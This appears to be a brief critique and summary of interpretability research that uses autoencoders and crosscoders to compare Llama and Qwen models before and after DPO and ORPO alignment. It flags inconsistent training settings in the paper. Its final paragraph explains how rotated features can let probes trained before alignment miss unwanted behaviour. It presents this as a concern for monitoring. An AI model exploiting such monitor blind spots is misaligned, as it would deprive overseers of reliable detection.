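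The autoencoder results need checking before anyone relies on them. The paper gives the dictionary 4,096 features, but the features it tracks in Llama and Qwen are numbered 15132 and 6910. It also reports training on 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048, which is only 98 updates, fewer than the 100 planned for learning-rate warmup. Either the paper misreports these settings or the autoencoders were barely trained.

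To compare the models before and after alignment more directly, the researchers used crosscoders, which learn one set of features for both models. Each feature has a direction and a strength in each model. Alignment has weakened a feature if its strength falls and rotated it if its direction changes. The researchers associated DPO with rotated features and ORPO with weakened ones, but the patterns varied between model families.

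Rotation could matter to developers who use probes to monitor a model for unwanted behaviour. A probe trained before alignment detects a feature along a particular direction, so if DPO rotates the feature, the probe can miss it even though the model still represents it. Retraining the probes after each round of fine-tuning takes little compute compared with the fine-tuning.
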